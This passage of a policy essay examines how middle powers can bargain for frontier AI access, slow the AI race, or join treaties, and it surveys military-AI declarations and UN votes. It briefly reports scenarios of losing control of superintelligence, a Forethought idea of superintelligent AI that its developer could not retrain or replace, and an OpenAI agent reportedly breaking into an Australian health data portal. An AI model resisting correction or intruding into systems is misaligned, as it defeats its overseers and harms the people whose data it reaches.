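Governments rarely agree to such terms quickly, and Leicht estimates that every six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. At that rate, a coalition that took two years to negotiate would pay about $900 billion.

The project would also depend on American companies for Nvidia's chips and, at first, for the coding agents its engineers would need to work as fast as their competitors. Washington could block access to both, and could retaliate by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence. Leicht suspects the project would be safest if nobody in Washington took it seriously until the chips had arrived. After that, it would need something to bargain with.

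### Chokepoints and the threat to withhold

Several middle powers control parts of the supply chain that American AI companies cannot do without. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, relays a list that Judith Dada drew up in *The Economist*. It includes lithography in the Netherlands, memory in South Korea and chip-making equipment in Japan, as well as weaker assets such as Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. The most important chokepoints are in hardware:

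| Step | Main supplier | What weakens its position |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, the only supplier | ASML makes the light source in California |
| Fabrication of the leading AI chips | TSMC in Taiwan | Taiwan relies on American help against China, and TSMC is building factories in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | Micron, an American company, makes it too |
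| Other chip-making equipment and materials | Many firms, several of the largest in Japan | American firms compete in much of this market |

A government that wanted access to frontier models could threaten to stop exports, though how soon the United States felt the effect would depend on the product. TSMC already owns many of ASML's machines, so a ban on new ones would take a year or more to limit the supply of chips, while a refusal to service the old ones would matter sooner. Chip companies use up memory continuously, so a Korean ban on memory exports could slow deliveries of AI chips within months. Either ban would also hurt countries outside the dispute, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide.

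The country making the threat would suffer too. Its companies would lose sales, and their customers would have a strong reason to pay competitors to replace them. The American government could also retaliate where the country is weaker. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. guywj concludes from the negotiations over export controls that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage and attracted more pressure, because the United States can escalate over security, finance and trade.

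A hypothetical example shows why such a threat is hard to believe. Suppose access to frontier AI is worth $50 billion a year to a country, and withholding its exports would cost it $20 billion in lost sales and $40 billion in American retaliation. The country would lose $60 billion to gain at most $50 billion, and Washington could work that out too. If five countries would each gain $50 billion from the same threat, the total benefit would be $250 billion, and the threat would make sense for the group. But the country that stops its exports would still lose $60 billion, so the other four would have to compensate it.

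guywj proposes that middle powers form a coalition to pool their chokepoints before they consider spending $500 billion on a model. The United States could break up this coalition in the same way as Leicht's, by making separate offers to its members, but failure would cost much less. If it held together, its members could use the same organisation to build a model later.

Washington has already organised many of these suppliers. By June 2026, Pax Silica included 24 countries as well as the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean reports complaints that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and not binding, so membership does not guarantee access to anything. CEPA's *Pax Silica* adds that Washington asks partners to coordinate their export controls while letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee. That may annoy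 the partners, but it also shows them that American chip policy is negotiable.

Forethought advises middle powers not to develop frontier models, because catching up would be so hard. It suggests they make themselves useful to the United States in its competition with China by backing American foreign policy, hosting data centres and buying shares in leading AI companies in return for promises of access. If Washington still refused, they would turn to China and sell it the chips and chip-making equipment that now go to America. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

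A country might lose its access just by preparing for that switch. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, cites a *Wired* report that the June cut-off was partly a response to Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials accused of having ties to China. Leicht expects such ties to count against any company that wants early access to the most sensitive models. A believable Chinese alternative could therefore strengthen a middle power's bargaining position over ordinary commercial models but weaken it over the models that matter most for security.

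Forethought also suggests that allies might one day demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off. It also proposes superintelligent AI that would refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would have to be unable to retrain or replace such a system, and that outsiders would find this very hard to verify. A government that could not get a commercial contract honoured is unlikely to win either concession.

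### Trading data centres for access

A country can also offer the United States something it wants. American AI companies are short of computing power to run their models, and Leicht's main proposal is for middle powers to host data centres for them. He suggests about one gigawatt of capacity, built within one to two years. In return, the AI company would guarantee to sell its models in the host country whenever it sold them in the United States.

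Leicht would make the agreement with the company rather than with the American government. Britain's technology deal with Washington was supposed to include data centres, but it ran into the dispute over food standards in December 2025. OpenAI later withdrew from part of its British project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht hopes that a company with billions of dollars invested in a country would lobby American officials not to cut off that country's access. As far as he knew when he spoke in June, no company had signed such an access guarantee.

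The host's main contribution would be speed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Moderate tariffs on servers would cost about a third as much as the delay. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second place among possible locations, ahead of the United States. Governments might therefore gain more by speeding up planning permission and grid connections than by offering subsidies, since the companies would pay for most of the construction themselves. Local opposition to power lines and data centres could be a serious political problem.

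The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest with this approach. Chatham House regards this as bargaining from strength, because the country used its money and energy to win access to advanced models and became the first foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme. But Leicht thinks the Emirates had to work hard just to persuade Washington to let them import the chips, and could not have asked for much more.

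A guarantee of equal treatment would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because Americans lost it too. Such a guarantee would help more if the United States restricted a model abroad while keeping it on sale at home. Models too dangerous for general sale would need a separate arrangement, in which foreign companies and agencies met American security standards. The strategy fails if the American government overrules the company, and the host must then rely mainly on the company's lobbying.

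Industry can also give a country something to trade. In an essay from early 2025, Leicht treats AI as a multiplier of the capacity a country already has. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the industrial capacity of the United States is 100 and China's is 150. To match China's output, the United States would need AI that raised output per unit of capacity to 1.5 times the Chinese level. If allies added 80 units, they and the United States could together match China's output even if American AI were about a sixth less effective than China's. The United States would therefore have a reason to share its AI with countries whose factories can use it.

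This works only while the allies' factories are useful to the United States. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* warns that unless manufacturers modernise so that AI can work closely with them, the United States will rebuild that capacity at home. Selling a robotics factory to a foreign buyer might raise a few billion dollars now but lose the country its part in a much larger industry later.

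### Rapid adoption

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), by Leicht and Dean Ball, argues that middle powers cannot win the race to build frontier AI and should be glad to be free of it, but can still win the race to put AI to use. Unlike the poorest countries, they have working bureaucracies and industries for AI to improve. RUSI makes a similar case for Britain and Canada, and suggests uses such as automating farm work and making shipyards more productive.

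A country can spread AI quickly without building the best model, and some countries without frontier models are already ahead of the United States in everyday use. Microsoft estimated that about 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI tools at the end of 2025, compared with about 28 percent in the United States. These figures don't measure what people achieve with AI, so a worker who uses a chatbot to write emails counts as much as an engineer who uses AI to redesign a factory.

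Adopting AI costs governments much less than building models. In his 2025 essay, Leicht advised governments to buy enough computing power to run essential systems domestically and spend the rest on making their strongest industries ready for AI, borrowing if necessary. Much of the burden of adoption falls on people whose jobs change or disappear. Leicht and Ball accept that governments will have to find new ways to support these people, but don't say how.

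They also leave open how a country could secure its access to imported AI. This is the main objection to their strategy, because a country that has rebuilt its hospitals and tax office around an American model has more to lose if the supply stops. Forethought suggests that heavy use protects a country, since the supplier would lose a valuable customer by cutting it off. But the supplier would lose one customer among many, while the country could lose systems its whole economy depends on.

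The seriousness of the objection depends on which models a country needs. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites Ball and Leicht's observation that no rich country lacks abundant electricity, and points out that this supports access to good models in general, not to the very best. A hospital or tax office has no rival to keep up with, so it could switch to an open-weight model with some disruption if the government had kept enough computers and skilled staff to run it.

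Leicht himself recommends such a combination in *Import Imperatives*. He would have a government keep models below the frontier under its own control and import the best ones through several separate deals. A model like Motif 3 might be well worth its price for this purpose, even though it is far from the frontier. Adoption remains a poor strategy for a country that needs the newest systems for its defence and has nothing to offer in return for them. It can also fail without any cut-off in access, if companies buy AI but don't change how they work.

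### Which strategy suits which country

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies, each for a different kind of country: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing resources with other states, and hedging by using AI from several suppliers. Building a national frontier model is not one of the four.

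Specialisation suits countries with an industry to build on, and Chatham House advises them to focus on one or two areas. Sharing works best among states that trust one another and face the same threats. A few Nordic or Gulf countries might manage it more easily than the whole EU, which Chatham House does not expect to lead at the frontier however much its members pool their resources. Hedging suits Japan and Singapore, which have the experts to run a mix of foreign and domestic systems, but it may make every supplier suspicious. A country in serious danger may do better to align with a superpower.

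Brookings is more hopeful about joint action, arguing that middle powers can preserve meaningful choice if they act together. Its *Is AI sovereignty possible?* sets a goal of "managed interdependence", which means examining each part of the AI supply chain and deciding where dependence is acceptable. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* cites a count of 103 capabilities that a fully sovereign country would need and says that no treasury could fund them all. It recommends spending on positions that other countries could not abandon at an acceptable cost.

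By that test, South Korea should probably put its memory industry ahead of its frontier model, and Norway has more to gain from its electricity than from an AI lab of its own. A country with no chokepoint and little spare electricity has fewer choices. It can adopt AI quickly and keep an open-weight model as a fallback, or join a coalition in which others hold the valuable assets and will expect something in return.

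### Which strategies add to the race

A pooled project that reached the frontier would add far more to the race than a national programme that stayed well behind. Leicht's plan would deliberately give the leaders another close rival, because he thinks only parity would protect the project's members.

Trading data centres for access speeds up the leaders by giving them more computing power. One gigawatt can run roughly half a million chips of the kind that South Korea's teams receive in the thousands. Even if an American company used the foreign site only to serve customers, that could free its chips elsewhere for training. Forethought's proposal that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars in leading AI companies would speed those companies up more directly. A country that did both could add far more to frontier development than it would by building a mediocre model of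 its own.

Holding a chokepoint in reserve does not add to the race, and a country could use it to ask for safer development as well as access. Asking for both would be difficult, because a government whose data centres and investments depend on an American laboratory's success has a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, on top of any fear of losing access.

Adoption also adds to the race when it sends money to frontier companies. A country adds much less if it uses open-weight models for most work and buys the best American systems only where it needs them. Its government has no frontier work to stop, so it does not have to choose between racing and stopping. It still has to accept being some months behind in most things and find a way to defend its networks when the best tools are not for sale.

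## Ways of slowing down, alone and together

A country that adopts AI quickly, keeps an open-weight model in reserve and accepts being a few months behind has done nothing to slow the race. If an American or Chinese developer lost control of its systems, or if the two superpowers went to war over AI, middle powers such as Canada and Japan would suffer along with everyone else. They therefore have a selfish reason to want the leaders to slow down.

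### What an uncontrolled race could do to a bystander

Researchers at Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations that want to prevent the development of ASI, have modelled where an unrestrained race would lead. They predict one of three outcomes. One superpower might gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other state. Developers might lose control of a powerful AI, which would kill or permanently disempower humanity. Or the trailing superpower might attack the leader's AI programme and start a major war. They think such an attack is likely if the trailing superpower can see or predict the leader's progress well enough to know that it will lose if it waits.

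A middle power has little chance of winning this race, so it might side with a superpower and hope for the best. The researchers call this the "Vassal's Wager". For it to succeed, the superpower must build ASI first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war. Even then, the middle power could do nothing if the superpower later decided to ignore its sovereignty.

The odds fall quickly when several things must all go well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks its patron has a 60 percent chance of winning, then an 85 percent chance of keeping control, an 85 percent chance of avoiding war and a 60 percent chance of treating its allies decently afterwards. The chance that all four go well is only about 26 percent.

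But a neutral country faces the same danger of war or loss of control, and the winner may feel it owes that country less. The Vassal's Wager can be a bad bet and still the best one available to a country that cannot influence the race. The case against it therefore depends on how well the other ways of slowing the leaders down would work.

The forecast depends above all on AI taking over most AI research, and on the best AI then producing the fastest improvements, so that the leader's advantage keeps growing. Without a growing lead, nobody is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a laggard has less reason to attack. The Conjecture and ControlAI researchers accept that the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI automates research. They still expect trouble in that case, because weaker AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, and middle powers would lose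 influence if the superpowers' companies automated much of their economies.

So far the followers have kept up, a pattern that *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian research institute oiip, calls the "rubber-band dynamic". A lead of a few months may also be worth less than the forecast implies. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that China would probably remain a great power if its AI were always nearly as good as America's. Present trends therefore don't support the forecast of a growing lead, but none of this refutes it, because the forecast concerns a time when AI does most of the research.

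Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of almost the same three dangers, but in their account war might not require a growing lead. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Military AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments might each believe that they would win. Even a mistaken fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could make a state quick to strike. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which counts against a forecast of two state-run races.

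A government can therefore doubt much of the forecast and still want a slowdown, because loss of control requires only a dangerous system that nobody can stop. Even a country on the other side of the world would have no protection from such a system.

### Acting alone

Halting AI development in a middle power would not delay frontier AI while the superpowers continue, but it would matter if they stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if both superpowers halted and nobody else did, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

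Rules about what companies may sell reach further. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold for frontier models. The developer must then test the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

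These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue equals about eleven days of a company's sales. If a safety requirement would delay a leading model by a month, the developer might do better to pay the fine. Removing the model from the market is a much stronger threat, but Europeans would lose access to it. Companies can also choose to stay out of the market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new version of its Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

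The Act is most likely to affect development when compliance is cheap and making a separate product for Europe is expensive. A company that has to test a model for Europe will probably use the results everywhere. But the Act doesn't limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it. It also has little power over a model that never leaves the laboratory, such as one that a company uses only to help build its successor. This gap is serious if the main danger comes from automated AI research.

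Anton Leicht expects the Act to fail as soon as it becomes a real burden. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, written before the enforcement powers took effect, he argues that an American developer annoyed enough by a rule could call on the US government for help. He thinks the safety chapter of the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, is a very effective tool for carrying out that part of the law. But he doubts that the Act has added enough to California's own transparency law to justify the effort.

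He thinks it is too late for this kind of regulation. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread abroad because officials worked out the details before most politicians were paying attention, and companies had adapted by the time opposition grew. Everyone is now paying attention to AI, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that affect American companies.

The Commission would test Leicht's prediction if it ordered the withdrawal of a leading American model over a risk that its developer considered acceptable. If it stood by that order under threat of American tariffs, Leicht would be wrong. A request for documents would not test the prediction, because it would burden the company very little. Until the Commission stands by such a withdrawal order, the Act looks useful for spreading inexpensive safety practices but weak as a way to slow anyone down.

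### A coalition without the superpowers

Several markets together might be large enough even if one alone is too small. The Conjecture and ControlAI researchers propose an agreement that middle powers could begin without American or Chinese support. Members would accept inspections that prevent ASI at home, then press all other countries to join.

The agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, countries could sign without provoking a superpower or paying for measures too weak to work.

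A club of rich democracies could not meet the population requirement by itself. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30 percent of the world's GDP but have only about 9 percent of its people. They would need India, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The EU and India alone could narrowly meet both thresholds, so India would have a very strong position in any negotiation.

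Once the agreement was in force, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to other countries and restrict imports of AI services from them. The researchers cite the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents for such controls. The agreement would also define dangerous kinds of AI research and set a penalty for each. As a country went further with such research, members would move from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The target would know the penalties in advance, and because members would take each step together, it could not easily single out one of them for revenge.

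As a last resort, members would use force, treating the most dangerous research as a threat equivalent to an armed attack and claiming a right to defend themselves. The legal basis for this is very doubtful. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend this to an imminent attack, but training a model is hard to describe as either. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Middle powers would make the same claim against countries with far larger armed forces and thousands of nuclear weapons between them.

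The researchers hope it would never come to that. As more countries joined, those outside would lose more by staying out. Eventually each superpower might see that joining first could badly weaken the other, leaving it almost completely isolated as the last country outside. They also warn that the plan has to start early, because once a superpower believes ASI is close, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

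Even if the coalition held together, the pressure would take effect slowly, because the superpowers could keep using their existing chips after a ban on new ones. The members would feel the effects much sooner. If they restricted American AI services, they would suffer the kind of loss that Washington caused in June 2026, but with no end date.

### Why countries might not join, or might leave

Every country benefits from a safer world whether or not it helped create one, so each has an incentive to let others do the work. Suppose 20 equal countries could join, membership costs each one $30 billion a year in lost trade and foreign retaliation, and each new member reduces the danger by an amount worth $5 billion a year to each of the 20. If everyone joins, each country gains $100 billion a year and loses $30 billion. But a country deciding alone would lose $30 billion by joining and gain only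 $5 billion in extra safety.

Requiring a minimum number of members solves part of this problem. If the agreement takes effect only once 15 countries have signed, the fifteenth country gains $75 billion of safety for $30 billion by signing. The sixteenth country has no such reason to sign. A member that leaves later saves $30 billion and loses only $5 billion, unless its departure ends the whole agreement. In this example, joining is clearly the better choice only if the coalition's trade restrictions cost outsiders more than $25 billion a year.

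Washington could give members much stronger reasons to leave by making separate offers and threats to each, as it could with a pooled frontier project. When a critic of the plan raised this, a co-author conceded that the first version had not dealt with it and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties would help keep members in but make governments more reluctant to sign.

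The author mainly replied that the coalition needs leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger. A prime minister who thinks that even the best version of ASI would end her country's independence would be hard to bribe. That may be true of one prime minister, but the agreement would have to last through elections in every member state, possibly for decades. An opposition party could campaign on cheaper and better AI, and it would have a good case as long as nothing had gone wrong.

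Leicht thinks the plan is honest about what it would take to stop ASI from outside, and that these requirements show why it cannot work. He objects that members that change their minds would have no way out, and that they would gain a great deal by defecting. He doubts that such different countries could ever agree to it. He is no more hopeful about the campaign for the UN to adopt "red lines" on AI, because he cannot imagine an American government letting other countries decide what it may do.

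More broadly, Leicht complains that safety advocates in middle powers are working against their own countries' interests. They ask governments to use scarce influence for the benefit of the whole world. Some have hesitated to support European computing projects because those might create another competitor in the race. Leicht thinks these advocates lose the trust of officials who might otherwise listen, and also hurt their colleagues in the United States, who have to deny that they want to import European regulation.

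Whether slowing AI is against the national interest depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Under the illustrative numbers in Roussel and colleagues' model, a middle power faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, which it can do almost nothing to reduce alone. A government that put the risk at even 5 percent would have a self-interested reason to try to restrain the leaders. Leicht's complaint is stronger against one country's share of the effort, because that country would bear the full burden of its own actions and receive only a small part of the benefit.

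He thinks safety advocates should help their countries prepare for AI that those countries can't control. He argues that criminals may attack rich middle powers first because their governments are less prepared than the US government. A European government that can't regulate a dangerous model has to invest in defences against it, and much of that work would also protect other countries. He accepts that middle powers might one day influence AI development again if they first became strong enough to matter.

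The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* draws the opposite conclusion from the same situation. It argues that the job of building international safety rules now falls to Europe, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia, because the superpowers have put their own interests first. These may be the countries willing to do it, but their willingness doesn't give them any power over companies in California.

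### Stopping AI out of desperation

Leicht also fears that some middle powers will try to stop AI anyway, and do it badly. *The Awareness Gap* describes a hypothetical country that prepared too late, watches its industries and tax revenue disappear, and might decide that its best remaining hope is to obstruct the technology. The Netherlands could block exports of ASML's machines. Many countries could pass rules that slow the spread of AI, which would reduce the leading companies' revenue and discourage investors. A more aggressive government might impose sanctions on laboratories or sabotage data centres.

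Leicht thinks a chip embargo would be economic suicide, but that a government might feel it had no other choice. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that outsiders can't influence development. If one desperate government could hold up the supply of chips, then middle powers do have influence, though on his account they can't use it without ruining themselves.

Desperate action would also be worse for safety than a planned coalition. A country that cut off chip exports to save its economy might resume them as soon as it got money or access to models, and the race would continue. It would have little reason to ask for inspections. Either superpower might mistake a sudden embargo or act of sabotage for an attack by the other. The United States therefore has a security reason to share the benefits of AI.

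### An agreement led by the United States and China

Most of these difficulties would shrink if the superpowers wanted to stop. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California published a complete draft treaty for that case in November 2025. They believe that ASI built with anything like today's methods could cause human extinction. They want to postpone it until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

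The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored building. People could keep using existing models.

The 10²⁴ limit is a hundred times lower than California's threshold for frontier models. It would very probably end South Korea's national programme, since the R1 model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 used about four times that much compute. Middle powers would give up most of their plans for sovereign models in return for an end to the race.

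The draft also restricts research, which makes it much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and developers could build it without breaking the limit. Even a strict cap on training would therefore stop working eventually unless the search for better methods was also stopped.

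Power under the treaty would belong almost entirely to Washington and Beijing. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. Other countries would have a much smaller part:

| | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the treaty** | Adopt amendments by agreement between themselves | Can suggest amendments, which the Council may ignore |
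| **Approving medium-sized training runs** | Their inspectors must both approve, on site | Must admit the inspectors, even for their own companies' models |
| **Inspecting a suspected cheat** | Must both agree to the inspection | Can request one |
| **Paying the regular budget** | Pay all of it | Pay nothing unless they join the Council |

Under the current draft, Japan could not get an American data centre inspected if the United States objected. The treaty banning chemical weapons is fairer on this point, because an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

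Leaving would also be very hard. A country would have to give a year's notice and then give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. South Korea would lose the factories that make it important. Even after a country left, others could sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build ASI. On paper, the same rules apply to the United States and China, but it is hard to imagine anyone enforcing them against either.

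Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects who has the power and that a small council can act faster. They would let the council admit states with "specific leverage" over AI development. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could claim seats on that basis. Their best chance of getting them would be before they signed, while the superpowers still needed their cooperation.

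Middle powers could also help enforce a treaty between the superpowers. One option, which Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft, is to put important AI facilities in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner left the treaty. A Norwegian data centre full of American and Chinese chips, for example, would give both countries a reason to stay in. The host would gain influence, but it might also become a target in a crisis.

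### Whether everyone has to join

Scher and colleagues say that a halt must extend to every country. In a separate post, MIRI argues that a halt could still work with some countries outside it, as long as the members control the supply of advanced chips. Outsiders could not buy new chips or the machines to make them, and their old chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also bar their citizens from helping with banned research abroad, watch for secret projects, and disrupt them if necessary.

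MIRI would give countries that join access to members' computers for safe uses, and punish those that stay out by banning imports of their AI services. It recognises that small states have a particular reason to stay out, because monitoring the rest of the world is expensive and their share would be a heavy burden on a small economy and intelligence service. But it expects the superpowers to pay for most of the early work, so smaller countries could join later for much less.

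This is a reasonable answer to the fear that one rogue state could ruin everything, but it assumes that the United States, China and their close allies are all members. The argument is much weaker for a coalition of middle powers alone. Such a coalition would control some of the machines and memory, but the countries it wanted to stop would own most of the existing chips and employ most of the researchers.

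Members would also have to stay in the treaty for a long time. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. These alliances show that hostile governments can cooperate against a greater danger. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous ASI would be. MIRI accepts that the danger is not yet clear to everyone and expects it to become clearer, but this would have to happen before anyone built the system the treaty is meant to prevent.

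### What the superpowers have agreed so far

In Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they met again in Washington and agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The American side calls the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". China said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

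The White House gave no date for opening the channel under the September terms and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side calls the other.

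On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). A summit in Shenzhen the following week was to take the dialogue further. Bessent added that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

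These terms don't require anyone to slow down. They resemble the early steps toward a treaty that Scher and colleagues suggest, which include secure lines of communication between senior officials. But those steps also include a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids or hospitals, and advance notice of major training runs. The terms the two governments have described include neither. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

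The public terms of the dialogue between the United States and China give other countries no part in it. China says the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but it has not made this a condition of the talks. A warning channel between the two countries could easily leave out the country where the damage occurs. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal there. If something similar happened again, the United States could use the channel to warn China without being required to tell Australia.

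A middle power could ask for that duty without giving up its own AI projects or threatening anyone's chip supply, and in return it could offer reports of incidents on its own networks. Prompt warnings would give more governments direct evidence of how often AI systems escape control. The warnings would not slow the race, but the case for any stronger agreement depends heavily on that evidence.

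## Restraint and competition in military AI

A middle power's pause would barely change the frontier AI race, but restraint in military AI can achieve much more, though it is also much riskier for the state that tries it. Drones are cheap, and the software that steers them or picks out targets can run on a small computer, so a middle power and a hostile neighbour can compete as equals. If each does half of the development in their rivalry and one stops, the total falls by half unless the other speeds up, but the state that stopped might lose the next war.

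Military officers also worry less about superintelligence than about a system that mistakes an airliner for a missile, or a clash that escalates before commanders can stop it. Most of this harm would fall on the two rivals, so each has a direct interest in the other being careful. But a government that fears conquest more than an accident will still want the better weapons, whatever its rival does.

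Command software is a partial exception. If it runs on an American company's general-purpose model, the middle power again depends on a supplier that can cut it off.

### The A Coruña declaration

Two middle powers started the main series of summits on military AI, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026.

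Of the 85 states that attended the summit, 35 signed the declaration there, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number had reached 40 by 26 February, when the Singapore research institute RSIS published *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). More than 50 states had endorsed the 2023 text and more than 60 the 2024 one.

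The REAIM (2026) declaration invites governments, companies and others to take about twenty steps. These include keeping people legally responsible for what AI systems do, and using AI to support human judgement in military decisions without replacing it. The declaration also calls for armies to test systems for the tasks they will perform, train the people who use them, protect their data from tampering and keep records that investigators can check after an accident. Between states, it suggests voluntary measures such as sharing national policies, visiting one another's research centres and setting up lines of communication for a crisis.

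The declaration bans no weapon and has no legal force. It qualifies many of its steps with phrases such as "where appropriate" or "consistent with national security". It also leaves out three of the five main recommendations of a commission the Dutch government set up to advise on the subject. RSIS lists these as a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a network of experts to help states that lack their own.

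Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. In the weeks before the summit, European governments had worried that the United States might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. RSIS adds that governments lost momentum when the summit slipped from 2025 to 2026. It rejects the idea that UN talks drew support away, since the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsor the UN resolutions.

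The American objection was clearest at a UN vote three months earlier. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that American diplomats feared a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Trump administration therefore objected to what such texts might lead to as much as to what they required.

China's reasons are harder to establish. It endorsed the 2023 text but neither of the later ones. It did not oppose the UN resolution on military AI, so it may object more to REAIM as a forum than to the subject. An essay for the Asia Research Institute argues that Beijing prefers to work through the United Nations, where it can promote Chinese standards.

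### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI are not binding either, but every member can vote on them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records three votes from December 2025:

| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military AI in general** | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
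| **AI in nuclear command** | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| **Autonomous weapons** | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

South Korea and the Netherlands first proposed the general resolution in 2024. Only North Korea and Russia opposed it in committee that year, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for it in 2024 but against it in 2025. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the committee approved a third version on 30 October 2026, with 171 votes in favour. This version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use.

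Support falls sharply when a resolution affects weapons that the voting states already have. The nuclear resolution demands that humans keep control over nuclear command systems. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. A vote against does not show that a government wants machines to launch its missiles. Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of such decisions, but they would not accept a General Assembly demand to do so.

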